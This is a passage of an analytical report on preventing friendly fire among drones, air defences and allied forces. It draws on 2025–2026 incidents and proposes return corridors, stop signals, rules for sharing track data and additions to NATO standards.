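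Faulty equipment was only part of the cause. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) also cites too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and poor cohesion across the group. The two ships had spent nearly 60 per cent of their time under way apart. The case is strong evidence about how forces lose a shared picture of what is happening, but weaker evidence about drones, whose supervisors may notice an attack only when the video stops.

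### Kuwait and the Strait of Hormuz

Much less is known about the loss of three American F-15Es over Kuwait on 2 March 2026. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement from the US command for the Middle East, confirms that Kuwaiti air defences shot them down by mistake during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely. In October, the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) still listed the jets as friendly-fire losses but gave no cause for the mistake.

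Unofficial accounts disagree about who fired. Unnamed sources told Air & Space Forces Magazine that they suspected a Kuwaiti F/A-18, while Laird, in *What Operation Epic Fury Revealed About Air and Missile Defense*, blames radar operators on the ground. The difference matters because only a pilot might have been able to see the jets. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) notes that both types of aircraft carry IFF, but nobody has publicly explained why it did not prevent the attack. Until investigators do, the incident shows only that allied forces equipped to recognise one another can still fail to do so, in this case three times in one morning.

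In a more recent case, an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026 because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to a preliminary CENTCOM assessment reported in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026). It is unclear whether anything hit the jet.

### Counter-drone lasers near El Paso

Two incidents in Texas in February 2026 happened far from any battle, with much more time to coordinate. In the first, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) used a laser near El Paso that was on loan from the Pentagon. On 11 February the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which is responsible for the safety of civilian airspace, announced a ten-day closure of the airspace over the city, then lifted it within hours (The Texas Tribune, 2026). Accounts of what the laser was aimed at conflict. The administration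 blamed a cartel drone, an unnamed official told NPR that the target seemed to be a party balloon, and the Associated Press reported that the laser hit nothing.

On 26 February the military used a laser to shoot down a drone near Fort Hancock that turned out to belong to Customs and Border Protection (CBP). *Our heads are exploding* (Funk and Toropin, 2026) quotes a joint statement by the agencies that described the drone as "seemingly threatening" and said it was flying in military airspace. Senator Maria Cantwell wrote in a letter that CBP had not told the military about the flight, and that leaders of the Pentagon, the FAA and the Department of Homeland Security had acknowledged at a classified briefing that there were serious failures between their agencies (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026).

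Federal law already required the agencies to coordinate with the FAA before using such weapons, but they lacked a working procedure for doing so. At Fort Hancock, even a shared list of that day's flights might have been enough. DefenseScoop's *Senators criticize agencies over dual counter-drone incidents in Texas* (2026) reported that Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, agreed with Cantwell, a Democrat, that coordination had been poor.

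The government has since made one change that should help and another that could have the opposite effect. In November, five departments signed an agreement under which the FAA assesses the safety of proposed counter-drone systems and can restrict airspace if it sees a remaining risk, according to Newsroom America's *Five Federal Agencies Sign Counter-Drone Agreement Led by White House Task Force* (2026). Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Defense Secretary Hegseth told officials the same month to record any delay or denial of a counter-drone request as a "risk of inaction".

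Slow approval can get people killed, but an official who must write down only the danger of saying no will learn to say yes. The form should also have a line for what the weapon might hit by mistake.

### Corridors that open and close

The coastal force can make its drones easier to recognise by agreeing when and where they will return. Eight drones flying 100 metres apart at 25 metres a second pass a given point in 28 seconds. If each of the six groups gets a two-minute window, the corridor is open for 12 minutes that day. An enemy drone arriving at a random time would have less than a 1 per cent chance of finding it open.

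An enemy could do better by following a group of drones home, so the battery's crew should count the returning drones, and Marsh should tell the crew how many to expect. If Group 3 left with eight drones and lost two, but eight objects come back, two of them are not Marsh's. A drone that misses its window should land at an agreed place away from the battery. The force may lose a $2,000 drone that way, but that is better than holding the corridor open for it.

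The airspace plan also has to cover where drones go when they are ordered to stop or lose their control link. Marsh's stop order tells Group 3 to climb to 200 metres and wait. If friendly helicopters fly at that height, the order could cause a collision. Planners need to reserve the waiting height and every lost-link route before launch, and to keep artillery fire out of both.

### One authority for each shared area

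Within a swarm, a table of authority sets out who may give orders. Units that share an area but do not command one another need something similar. For the bay, one named controller should know about every planned flight and attack, and units should need that controller's permission to enter the area or fire into it, except in immediate self-defence. The controller only needs to approve a box, a height band and a time, which leaves the drones free to coordinate their own paths within those limits.

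A single controller can become a bottleneck or a target. If units cannot reach the controller or a deputy, existing permissions should remain valid until they expire, and no unit should receive new ones. During a long failure, the bay would gradually empty of armed drones, which might help an enemy. A commander should therefore divide the coast into several areas, each with its own controller.

Anyone whose forces come under friendly fire also needs a quick way to stop it. The US Navy has a code word for suspected friendly fire, "Bittersweet", but a drone has no pilot to call it out. If Marsh sees a missile rising towards Group 3, Marsh should be able to send a signal that makes the battery hold fire in that corridor for 30 seconds while its crew checks. The hold should apply only to the corridor, since an enemy drone at 50 metres a second could fly 1.5 kilometres in that time. The crew should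 be able to override the hold to fire at an object that is attacking them.

### Frequencies for jamming and for control

American planners keep a list of frequencies that their own jammers should avoid. This list works well when each important radio net has a fixed frequency, but less well when drones hop between frequencies to escape enemy jamming or when both sides fly commercial drones on the same bands.

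The soldiers with the jammer and the coastal force could share a band by taking turns. If the soldiers jam for 60 seconds and then pause for 25, at least one of the renewals sent every 20 seconds falls in each pause. Unless something else blocks the signal, no drone goes longer than 100 seconds without a renewal, which is within the two-minute limit. Enemy drones also regain their links during the pauses, so in an emergency the soldiers may need to jam continuously. Before doing so, they should warn the coastal force so that supervisors can stop attacks in progress and the battery can expect 48 drones to return.

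Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* that Hegseth has also ordered a review to speed up approval of frequencies for counter-drone equipment. The same directive makes one task force responsible for keeping shared hazard assessments. Those assessments should list which friendly control links each jammer can cut. Otherwise, faster approval will only lead to jammers interfering with those links sooner.

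### What sharing data gains and what it spreads

Laird argues for sharing tracks partly because forces that track aircraft separately may fire at the same target twice. Sharing can also prevent mistaken attacks, depending on how the network handles conflicting identifications. Suppose the battery, a warship and a fighter patrol all observe the same drone. Each mislabels a friendly drone as hostile 2 per cent of the time and recognises an enemy drone 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others.

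| Rule for labelling a drone hostile | Friendly drone labelled hostile | Enemy drone labelled hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Each unit relies on its own label | 2% for each unit | 90% for each unit |
| One unit's "hostile" label spreads to all three | 5.9% | 99.9% |
| Two of the three must agree | 0.12% | 97.2% |

Requiring two units to agree before labeling a drone hostile catches more enemy drones and produces fewer false hostile labels than having each unit work alone. Letting any unit's label spread to the others catches almost every enemy drone, but it nearly triples each unit's chance of holding a false hostile label, and three weapons may then fire at the same misidentified target. The network should therefore share each unit's observations but keep the units' labels separate until it compares them.

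These figures make the network look better than it is, because often only one radar can see a small drone flying low over the water, which leaves no second reading to compare. In that case the screen should show that the label comes from a single source, and a person should check it against the corridor times before firing, if there is time.

Units need to share corrections to a track's label as well as the label itself. At the Gettysburg's headquarters, the right symbols were on a screen before anyone ordered a halt. When one unit changes a track from hostile to friendly, every weapon assigned to that track should drop it automatically until the weapon's crew checks the track again. Changing a track from friendly to hostile should never trigger a weapon automatically. An enemy who could forge a change to friendly could protect its drones for a while, so these messages need the same kind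 of code as a stop order.

### When the shared network fails

The Gettysburg's crew could have coped better if they had known their network was broken. A jet flying at 250 metres a second can be 15 kilometres from its last reported position after one minute, so a position several minutes old is of little use for identification. Screens should show the age of each report, and a friendly track that stops updating should change to "friendly, position uncertain" rather than disappear or become an unknown.

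Each unit also needs a simple local rule. When the battery loses the network, its crew could fire only at objects that are attacking it or heading for the defended beach outside an open corridor. The corridors still work because everyone already has the times and can follow them without a radio link. Voice radio can carry the most important changes, such as a late group or a crippled aircraft. The battery will miss some enemy drones under this rule. Commanders can reduce these misses by having crews practise the rule without the network, since crews who have never done so will probably be slower to notice its loss.

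### Joint command and control, and NATO standards

Combined joint all-domain command and control is the Pentagon's programme for connecting sensors and weapons across the services and with allies. Parts of it clearly work. In a 2021 test in New Mexico, the US Army's air-defence network, IBCS, combined data from several services' sensors and guided an interceptor to a mock cruise missile despite jamming. The wider effort is harder to judge. GAO reported in 2025 that the Pentagon still lacked a framework for guiding its investments and measuring progress.

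Successful interceptions show that a network can deliver a good track to the right weapon, but they provide little evidence of how it handles a bad one. Testers could measure this by planting a false hostile track, counting how many units accept it, and timing how long the correction takes to reach them all.

NATO's standard for controlling uncrewed aircraft, STANAG 4586, defines five levels of access. The first gives an ally a drone's data second-hand, and the second gives it directly. The third adds control of the cameras and other payload, the fourth control of the aircraft in flight, and the fifth launch and recovery. Allies can therefore share a drone without sharing everything about it, but no level gives an ally only the power to stop it. An allied officer who only needs to halt a drone near a hospital should not need the power to fly it there. A common stop message, which every allied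 drone would accept from an authorised sender, would be a small addition and probably the most useful one for safety.

Forces need joint training as well as common equipment. The Gettysburg and the jets belonged to the same navy and used the same data link, but investigators found that too little joint training had "adversely impacted interoperability", Task & Purpose reported.

### Limits that allies agree beforehand

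Allies operating in the same bay may have different rules for their drones. One might let drones attack any landing craft within a set area, while another requires an operator to mark each vessel. In a shared area, the stricter rule should apply to everyone, because an ally's crews cannot tell which drones are following which rule. A government that finds this too restrictive can ask for its own area, separated from the shared one by a strip where no allied drones may attack.

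The agreement should also cover identification codes, corridor times, the code word for friendly fire and who investigates an accident. It should name a liaison officer from each country who sits with the area controller and can reach that country's weapons crews directly. Before the operation, the allies should fly a few unarmed drones through one another's defences with weapons locked, and count how many the crews would have shot down.
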